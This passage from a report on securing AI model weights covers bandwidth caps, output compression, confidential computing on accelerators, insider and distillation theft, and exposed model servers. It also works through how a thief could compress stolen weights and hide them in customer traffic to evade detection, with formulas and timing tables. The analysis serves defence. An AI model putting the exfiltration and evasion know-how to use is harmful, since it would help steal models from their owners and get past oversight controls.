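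The measured ratios fall well short of the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt hoped for. Lossless compression at a ratio of 0.10 leaves about 1.7 bits per token, so the eight billion books would take up roughly 166 TB, more than the 100 TB of weights. Short rewrites would reduce the books to about 56 TB. Compression at these ratios could therefore allow a cap that rules out the theft instead of delaying it, but only for a model that is very large relative to the amount of text it writes.

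Two practical problems could reduce the savings. First, chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so the data centre has to send it in small pieces. Ten tokens at 1.7 bits each come to 17 bits, while an internet message's standard addressing information takes at least 320 bits. Greenblatt's solution was to bundle pieces of many users' answers into one message and design a leaner protocol to carry it. Second, both copies of the small model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that different hardware can produce slightly different numbers, and a tiny mismatch can garble everything that follows.

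### Ten answers of one bit each

The most extreme scheme in the paper works like the game of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The large model inside replies, and the small model revises its draft. Only the ten replies count against the cap, at one bit each. The questions need not be sent, because the data centre can run an identical copy of the small model on the same prompt to produce the same questions. For comparison, a full answer from Opus to a competition mathematics problem averages about 18,000 bits.

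Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one, on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. They measured the recovery rate, which is the share of problems Haiku solved after the ten replies, among those that it got wrong alone and a stronger model got right. The rate was 23% to 72% on the easier sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems, and the rate was below half on the other seven sets.

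Haiku achieved much of the improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 67% on that same small set, against 72% with Opus's help. On the competition mathematics problems, it did better alone, with 11% against 7%. Having to check its work seems to have helped Haiku about as much as the replies did. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied, an advantage it would not have with a real customer's question.

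The transcripts show how the scheme fails. Sometimes Haiku checked every step of a solution that had started from the wrong idea, and Opus confirmed each step. On programming tasks, Haiku often asked about side issues and missed the actual bug. Going from ten questions to a hundred brought only small and inconsistent gains. Nobody has tested the scheme on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing, which have no correct answer to check against.

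Rinberg does not consider the scheme ready for production. A customer who pays for a large model would often get a small model's mistake, with no sign that it was wrong. The data centre could simulate the small model's final answer and, if it is wrong, send the full answer with lossless compression. But that requires the large model to detect the error, and it uses up most of the saving. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the other half needed lossless compression at a ratio of 0.10, the theft would take about 20 times as long as with no compression, a smaller slowdown than short rewrites alone would achieve.

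## The case for encrypting the links and verifying the hardware

Air gaps and data caps are of little use between accelerators, which have to exchange huge amounts of data to work as one machine. The remaining option is to encrypt the data crossing the links so that it is useless to a thief. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD build chips that do this, and the large cloud providers and Apple sell services that depend on it. Cloud providers have a commercial reason to offer encryption, because companies that rent accelerators put their weights and their users' conversations on machines the provider administers. Encryption lets the provider promise that its own staff cannot read that data.

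InfiniBand and remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Ethernet, the fast networks used in data centres, suited supercomputers and storage systems, where one organisation owned every machine and had less reason to distrust the others on the network. Data still often cross these networks unencrypted. Before an RDMA network card lets a request read or write memory, it checks a 32-bit key carried in the request. On an unencrypted network, anyone who can read the traffic can also learn the key.

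The buses inside a server had a similar weakness. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, cites work from 2020 and 2021 showing that an eavesdropper on the memory and PCI Express buses could reconstruct a neural network. Chip makers have since begun to encrypt both buses, and NVIDIA's accelerators have supported this since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

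The network between servers has changed less. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks network cards from reading an accelerator's memory directly, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The data must instead go through the processor at each end, where software can encrypt them before they reach the network card. This is safer, but it gives up the direct access that makes RDMA fast.

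### From a key in the chip to a key for the weights

NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses in each accelerator at the factory. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one security processor on the chip can use this key. NVIDIA's certificates let outsiders recognise signatures that trace back to the key, so a counterfeit chip or a program imitating a chip cannot produce a valid signature.

When the accelerator starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The server's main processor (CPU) sets up a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the rest of the server. An administrator can start or stop this virtual machine but should not be able to see inside it. Intel and AMD each offer a version of this feature, and NVIDIA's protection requires one of them.

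The virtual machine and the accelerator then agree on a new key to encrypt the traffic between them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a connection that others can monitor.

The next step is attestation. The accelerator signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, and the CPU signs another on the virtual machine. A verifier, such as the service NVIDIA runs, compares both reports with known good values. If everything matches, the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights, which are stored encrypted on disk until then. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time step at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

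The weights still have to reach the accelerator, which is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory. Software therefore places an encrypted copy in a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches the copy over PCI Express and decrypts it internally. Answers return the same way. The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It gives each message a tag that exposes any tampering, and it varies the encryption for each message. Identical data therefore look different each time, and the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker records and resends.

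The data are unencrypted inside the accelerator's package, both in the computing cores and in the memory beside them. The session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets.

A thief who copies a terabyte of encrypted weights cannot use them without the key, but the key is so small that limits on outbound data will not stop someone from stealing it. The scheme is therefore only as secure as the rule for releasing the key and the hardware that holds it afterwards.

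### What NVIDIA's chips encrypt

The three most recent generations differ mainly in how they treat NVLink, the connection between accelerators.

| Generation | CPU to accelerator | Accelerator to accelerator | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 accelerators |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 accelerators |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs |

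On Hopper, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in the eight-accelerator mode to improve performance. The system isolates the eight chips as a group, which keeps other software out but would not stop someone with a probe from reading the data that passes between them. Blackwell encrypts those connections within a server.

Some models are too large for eight accelerators. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, so eight of them hold about 1.46 TB, slightly less than the 1.56 TB that Kimi K3 takes up. Eight of the newer B300s can hold it. A model split across two servers has to send its intermediate results between them by the slow route through the CPUs. Large training runs, which use thousands of accelerators, would have to do so constantly.

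Confidential mode also restricts some indirect routes to the accelerator's data. The management controller can read little more than the accelerator's health, and the chip disables its debugging port and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. The mode does not hide the size and timing of traffic or stop an administrator from cutting the power.

### The cost in speed

Published measurements of the cost range from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the delay between words.

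| Measured by | Accelerator | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering, well-configured software | 1–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering, standard software | 30–40% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Answering, optimised software | 1–7.5% less throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Answering | 13–27% less throughput |
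| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Answering | From 1% to over 100% more delay per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training | 10–13% more time |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Training | 18–32% less throughput |

The slowdown varies because confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic but delays communication between the CPU and the accelerator. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. But the CPU has to send the accelerator a stream of small commands, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each one. In their artificial test, a single step with about 181 commands took 2.4 times as long as usual. When they recorded the sequence in advance and triggered it with one command, the step took only 4% longer.

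Standard software also tends to wait each time the accelerator returns a finished token. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, traced part of the slowdown to this pause. Programs adapted for confidential mode have a separate worker wait while they continue with the next token.

Better software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. The slowdown is greatest while the model processes the prompt, when the accelerators exchange the most data. In one series of tests by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode cut throughput by 14% for answers of 256 tokens but by only about 1% for answers of 2,048. Using four accelerators instead of eight reduced the loss from 3% to 1.5%, and the four still delivered 94% of the eight's throughput.

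These figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but it reached that in only two of the fourteen configurations it published, and the average loss was just under 4%. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells private AI services that run in this mode, yet they published the least favourable figures. For answering questions, a loss of a few per cent on well-adapted software looks credible, because Asad and Grunseid's figures, obtained separately, are similar to NVIDIA's.

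The slowdown for training is much less certain. Both sets of results come from a single server with eight accelerators. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, where losing direct RDMA should slow training most. A laboratory deciding whether to train a leading model this way would have to run its own tests.

### What a phone checks before it sends a question

When a company protects its weights, it checks the server before it releases a key. A user's phone can likewise check the server before it sends a question. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way for requests too demanding for the phone.

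An ordinary encrypted connection lets the phone confirm that it has reached a computer belonging to the right company, but not what software that computer runs. The software might keep a copy of every question. Under Apple's design, the phone first obtains attestations from the servers that might handle the request. It checks that each attestation comes from genuine Apple hardware and that the software it describes appears in a public log of releases. The phone encrypts the request only after these checks pass, and it does so in a way that lets those servers decrypt the request but not the Apple load balancers that pass it along.

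A server with secretly altered software would therefore fail the check and receive nothing it could decrypt. Apple also publishes images of the operating system, so outside researchers can look for code that stores or leaks users' questions. *Proposal for new work item X.LLMCC* (2025), from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecommunication standards body, describes the service as stateless, meaning the servers do not keep a user's data after answering.

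The user still has to trust Apple to some extent, because the company makes the servers' chips and writes the phone software that performs the check. The public log helps only if competent outsiders study the releases. Even so, this system gives much stronger assurance than a privacy policy, because Apple could not change the servers' software without either publishing the change or failing the phone's check.

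### What the protection depends on

Thiergart and colleagues want encryption in the SL5 design, but they do not think current commercial accelerators are good enough for it. One reason is that Blackwell relies on the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. The weights pass through the confidential virtual machine before they reach the accelerator, and the virtual machine can also fully configure the accelerator. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore effectively breaks the accelerator's protection too. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in the CPU features involved, eight on AMD's version and four on Intel's.

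The SL5 draft would take the CPU out of this position. Weights would arrive encrypted from their origin, and only the accelerator would decrypt them, after blocking the host's access to the relevant memory. It would encrypt any results before restoring that access. Accelerators would also verify each other directly before exchanging data. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that this is possible.

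They also object that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. However, NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as inserting a device into the PCI Express or memory bus to record traffic, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which carries a high risk of destroying the chip. That risk would deter a criminal with one stolen accelerator, but it would hardly deter an SL5 attacker, who can afford to ruin many chips. The draft therefore calls for accelerators that detect tampering and suggests that they could respond by erasing their secrets.

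Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that the software is safe. An approved program may contain a flaw, and an insider who can approve programs could approve a malicious one. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about "composition attacks", in which a compromised host runs harmless, properly signed operations in an order that leaks data. An accelerator could prevent this by running operations only in an approved order, but the researchers know of no current commercial product that does.

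Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well the existing protection works. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers, but most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer the roles of the chip's security processors from patents and intercepted messages, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slows computation and assumed that it was secure. As a result, there is much better evidence about the speed of confidential computing than about its security. As a partial remedy, the SL5 draft proposes that buyers test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and keep the host out of protected memory.

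### New chips and new standards

NVIDIA expects confidential computing to become as ordinary as web encryption. In its white paper, the company compares the change to the move from HTTP to HTTPS and promises that customers' existing programs will mostly run unchanged. But the 30–40% performance losses on standard software suggest that customers will want to adapt their programs or wait for someone else to do it.

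A standard called TDISP would remove the bounce buffer by letting an accelerator or network card join the confidential virtual machine's protected area directly, over a connection encrypted in hardware. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first accelerator capable of this, but the CPU and the software have to support it as well. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their system. If both the accelerator and the network card supported TDISP, direct RDMA could work again inside the protected area, which would fix the most awkward gap in the present design.

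The protected group has also grown. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain that covers a whole rack. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the rack encrypts every bus in it. NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production. One rack could hold any of the models described so far without sending data through unprotected connections. Training across many racks still needs InfiniBand or Ethernet, which are outside the domain NVIDIA describes.

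Standards bodies have started to include some of these measures in their specifications, though less strictly than the SL5 draft. *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires a platform to start only through a secure boot process and to protect models and datasets in storage and in transit. It only recommends protecting the connection between the CPU and the accelerators, and it allows isolation instead of encryption. A data centre could therefore meet the specification without encrypting that connection.

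ETSI also recommends hardware-bound decryption, where only a platform with a designated accelerator can decrypt the model. ETSI singles this out as useful for small sites outside the main data centres, where a developer may want its model to run only on particular devices. A thief could not run a copy of the encrypted files on their own hardware, although stealing the whole device might still be worthwhile. The detailed procedure for confidential computing is in a non-binding annex.

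The ITU-T draft is firmer, and would require the owner's keys for both training data and weights to stay locked until attestation succeeds. It also says that vendors' systems offer different guarantees and perform attestation differently, so developers have to rework their software for each one. ITU-T plans to finish the text in December 2027.

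## The case that theft mostly takes other routes

Air gaps, caps and encryption protect the connections between machines, but a thief may not need to attack a connection. An employee can copy files, and an intruder can log in with someone else's password. An administrator can leave a server open to the internet. A customer can use a product's interface to copy what its model does. In all these cases the data leave over a link that the owner allows. People who take this view would therefore spend money on staff, passwords and accounts before spending it on shielded rooms.

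Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide the broadest support for the view that theft mostly takes routes other than communication links. They identified 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI models and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The experts rated human routes, especially those that exploit weak procedures or careless staff, as highly feasible for every class. These ratings are judgments, and nobody has a reliable count of actual thefts to compare them with. Known cases probably overstate the share of ordinary routes, because an upload or a customer account leaves records, while a tapped fibre may leave none.

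### People with access

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

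The pages described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers, including its custom AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure, not model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

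On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jurors agreed after three hours. The Department of Justice called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The department's account describes no flaw in a link. Google sells Google Cloud, so a connection to it from Google's offices would hardly look suspicious. The files were also small. At 3 kB of plain text per page, 2,000 pages come to about 6 MB, which a 1 Mbit/s link carries in 48 seconds. Even if drawings made the files a hundred times larger, the transfer would take only 80 minutes.

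The usual defence is data-loss monitoring, software that inspects outgoing files and raises an alarm or blocks the transfer when it finds protected material. Ding uploaded files for about eleven months, so such software would have had many chances to detect them. The software is less useful against someone who encrypts a file first or photographs a screen, and it cannot inspect a conversation.

Weights have also leaked through people who had permission to hold them, which required no attack on the developer's network. RAND lists one definite leak of a leading model and a second that arguably qualifies. Meta had given the first version of its Llama model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

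Two-person approval reduces this risk inside a company. No employee can copy the weights, send them to a partner or change who has access until a second employee agrees, so a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. RAND notes that most work with weights does not require free access to the whole file. Requests for a full copy should therefore be rare enough for someone to review each one, which would be impossible for every document a researcher opens.

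An outsider with a stolen password has much the same access as the employee it belongs to. The link encrypts the intruder's session as it would the employee's, and a firewall will normally let the session through. Companies can make a stolen password useless by itself by also requiring a physical security key.

### Services left open by mistake

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 TB of internal data through one misconfigured token, a web link with access rights built in. The researchers had published the link so that others could download open models, but it gave access to their whole storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could have downloaded the exposed data, about 24 times the download size of Kimi K3, through an ordinary cloud service.

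A more recent example is Ollama, a free program for running open models on your own machine. By default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, with no password required.

Researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet, on SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, they recorded 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. This total is cumulative, and 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three quarters of all sightings.

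Counts at a single time are lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,000 from a scan in February. In April, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reported more than 25,000, based on a query on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The same query had found 1,139 in September 2025. The blogger attributes only part of the increase to better indexing by Shodan.

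Some of the apparent servers are probably decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* excluded machines that offered an implausible number of services at once and counted about 10,600 exposed Ollama services among the rest. Therefore, probably between 10,000 and 25,000 real servers are open at any one time, with many more open briefly.

These scans are weak evidence about leading AI laboratories. More than half of the servers that SentinelLABS found were on the kind of network that serves homes and small offices. The most common models were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download, so stealing their weights would be pointless. The greater risk is to the data that the models can access. Nearly half of the servers advertised that their model could use tools, such as running code or querying other systems, and some had settings typical of a model that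 searches private documents. A stranger could ask such a model what the documents contain. SentinelLABS inferred the document search from the settings, so it is unclear how many servers held anything private.

An open server also exposes any flaw in its software. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) relayed a warning that an error in how Ollama loads model files could reveal parts of the server's memory to someone who had not logged in. The figure of 300,000 is far above the other counts. LeakIX points out that a password would keep strangers from reaching such flaws, though it would not remove them.

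Security engineers recommend that services stay closed to outside connections until someone deliberately opens them. Ollama starts closed, but this is not enough, because changing one setting removes the only barrier. A safer design would refuse outside connections until the owner had set a password. A company can also regularly scan its own internet addresses for servers that staff have opened.

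### Copying a model through its own interface

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

Anthropic has given the most precise figures. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In a letter from June, it alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

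Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

| Company | Alleged period | US models it allegedly distilled | Purpose, according to the agencies |
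|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Improving its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Improving its own models |

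According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of intermediaries to get around bans on Chinese customers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and both came out after that period. They also list gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, though OpenAI lets anyone download that model. These oddities make the lists harder to rely on, but they do not refute the main allegation.

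Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had answered similar claims before. A Chinese news report on *Kimi K3* quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying in July that the model's gains came from original architecture, not from copying existing models. It adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the model's release, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek had earlier said V3 learned from data collected on the web and that the company had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI.

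China's government rejected the accusation. As translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that this does not address the allegations against each company.

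Outside opinion is also divided. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July, before the agencies published their lists, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled K3. A Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) said that neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to sue over. The same article describes a letter in which NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying.

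Controls on links can do little about distillation, because someone distilling a model sends questions and receives answers over an encrypted connection, as any customer does. An air gap would end the service, and encryption protects the copier's session along with everyone else's.

A bandwidth cap does not help either. If each of the 28.8 million answers had been 1,000 tokens long, at two bytes per token, the whole campaign would have totaled about 58 GB, or 1.3 GB a day. Even a cap of 1 Mbit/s, far too low for a public service, would allow about eight times that daily amount.

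Someone who copies a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, gets less than a thief who takes the weights, and still has to do the training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A copy can more easily appear to match the original on popular tests than match it on everything.

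To catch theft through customer accounts, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. These checks may not be enough, because the accounts in Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy customer could easily reach. Such theft is easier to spot when a developer compares many accounts, and the agencies want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find.

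They also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. A customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies report that the companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

### What a cap still prevents

Supporters of egress limits can reply that even an insider has to move the weights over some link. Kimi K3's weights are about 260,000 times the size of Ding's 2,000 pages, if those pages total 6 MB. A hardware cap would slow an employee with a valid password as much as an outsider, as long as the employee could not change the cap or physically remove a drive. It would not have stopped the Llama leak, because the copies were already outside Meta's network.

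The reply fails for source code and documents because they are small. A million lines of code at 40 bytes each come to 40 MB, which takes a little over five minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s. The design of a model is smaller still, and RAND notes that an engineer can take it by remembering it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their protection for research techniques on compartmentalisation, which gives each person and system access to only part of the information. The restrictions tighten from the second of their five levels to the fifth. The researchers think leading developers could begin on the third level now. It includes formal rules for classifying data and a programme to detect insider threats, and would probably fit within an ordinary corporate structure. That supports starting with these measures, since the shielded buildings in the SL5 draft take years to prepare.

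According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company might reasonably give its weights a high level of protection and its techniques a lower one. The reverse would not be safe, because a thief who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques from them.

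## How long would it take to send out a model's weights?

If an egress limit can only slow a theft, it helps only if the company notices before the thief finishes. A careful thief hides the weights inside ordinary answers to customers, which is slower than using the link's full capacity but much harder to detect.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Davis Brown, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues describe the careful theft with two formulas. They assume that the thief already controls the server running the model and collects the hidden data through customer accounts. The first formula gives the time:

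days = size after compression ÷ (outgoing data the thief controls each day × share of it that can hide stolen data)

The second gives the chance of finishing unnoticed, where p is the chance that the company detects the theft on any one day:

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

A thief who controls 200 GB of a company's outgoing data a day, and can hide stolen data in 5% of it, could send out 10 GB of a model's weights a day. At that rate, stealing 2 TB of weights would take 200 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold first, to 125 GB, would shorten the theft to 12.5 days. If the company has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 13% to 88%. To limit the thief's chance to 1%, the company would need a 2.3% daily chance of detecting the uncompressed theft, or 31% for the compressed one.

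Brown and colleagues assume a 3.6 TB model, a size roughly calibrated to GPT-4. In their scenario, a thief has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use 10% of the data each account receives to send out the weights. They also assume 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. The table is calculated from their figures.

| What each user receives in a day | Stolen data sent per day | Time for the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
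|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 600 MB | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending each user one image per day speeds up the theft more than the 32-fold compression does. This strengthens the case for serving images, speech and video from separate machines.

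The second formula is cruder than the first, because p stays the same however much the thief sends. A thief who doubled the daily amount would probably be easier to notice. If the daily risk also doubled, the thief would gain almost nothing by sending faster, but compression would still help because it reduces the total amount to send. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own servers, which might give the thief away.

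### How far the weights can shrink

Developers usually compress a model so that it can run in that form, and they stop before its answers get noticeably worse. A thief only has to get the file out and can repair the damage from compression afterwards with more training, so Brown and colleagues argue that much stronger compression is worthwhile for a thief. They tested this on two small open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects in which guessing scores about 25%.

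| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5% | |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 8.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5% | |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 22.0 |

The paper's headline result, reported as 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss of accuracy, is for the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model. The loss is actually 1.6 percentage points, and going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold compression. The repair took only a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the developer had used. A control model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed file. But some damage doesn't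 show up in the exam score. On ordinary web text, the repaired model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The larger model did much worse. At 11-fold compression it lost 22 points and scored below the smaller model compressed 14-fold, so a thief would have been better off stealing the smaller model. Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens to repair the larger model, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so it is unclear how much of the loss a thief could recover with more training. At 5-fold and 7-fold compression, their technique scored about the same as an existing one designed for everyday use.

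They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might remain usable after 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter. There are good reasons to doubt this figure, which they inferred from the very low average error in the weights without running a full evaluation of the compressed model.

The first comes from information theory. If the weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve, no code can do better than this:

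smallest possible error ÷ variance of the weights = 2^(−2 × bits per parameter)

At 2 bits per weight, the smallest possible error is about 6% of the variance, and Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, notes that the best current codes come within about 10% of that limit. At 0.1 bits, the smallest possible error is 87%, which leaves very little of the original. Real weights may have structure that a code can exploit, but they would need a great deal of it for 0.1 bits to be enough. The error that Brown and colleagues measured may be low partly because larger models tend to have smaller individual weights, which makes any error in them smaller in absolute terms. Llama-3-70B may also be an unusual case, since *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) found it notably robust to many kinds of compression.

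A second reason is how much information a model stores. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models on random data until they could absorb no more, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold about 31 GB of memorised information, while the 160-fold compressed file would be under 1 GB. However, a model may not be full, and a thief may not want everything in it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes facts from skills such as reasoning, which newer models pack into fewer parameters. Across 100 open models, it found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. Extreme compression might therefore yield a model that reasons fairly well but has lost many facts, some of which it could look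 up.

Compression research in 2026 supports more moderate figures. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 4 bits per parameter as well established and 2 bits as maturing. Going below 1 bit requires a different way of representing the weights, which the paper demonstrates on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports a version at 0.7 bits. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that 1.58 bits is the limit. That argument concerns models that stay compressed, so it does not rule out further compression by a thief who later restores full precision and retrains.

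Kim also shows why a short exam is a poor test of a compressed model. One published 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of the original on competition mathematics but solved only 63% as many tasks on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming jobs that take an AI agent about 50 minutes each. Kim's own 3-bit and 2.5-bit versions solved 47 and 46 tasks, against 44 for the original, a difference within the noise. The 2-bit version solved 33. Kim tested only one model, with one attempt per task, but the results are the best evidence so far that a capable model can shrink about sixfold and still do long, difficult work without any repair.

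The next table applies these results to the example of 2 TB of weights, with 10 GB sent out each day and a 1% daily chance of detection.

| Compression from 16 bits | Evidence that the model still works | Days needed | Chance of success |
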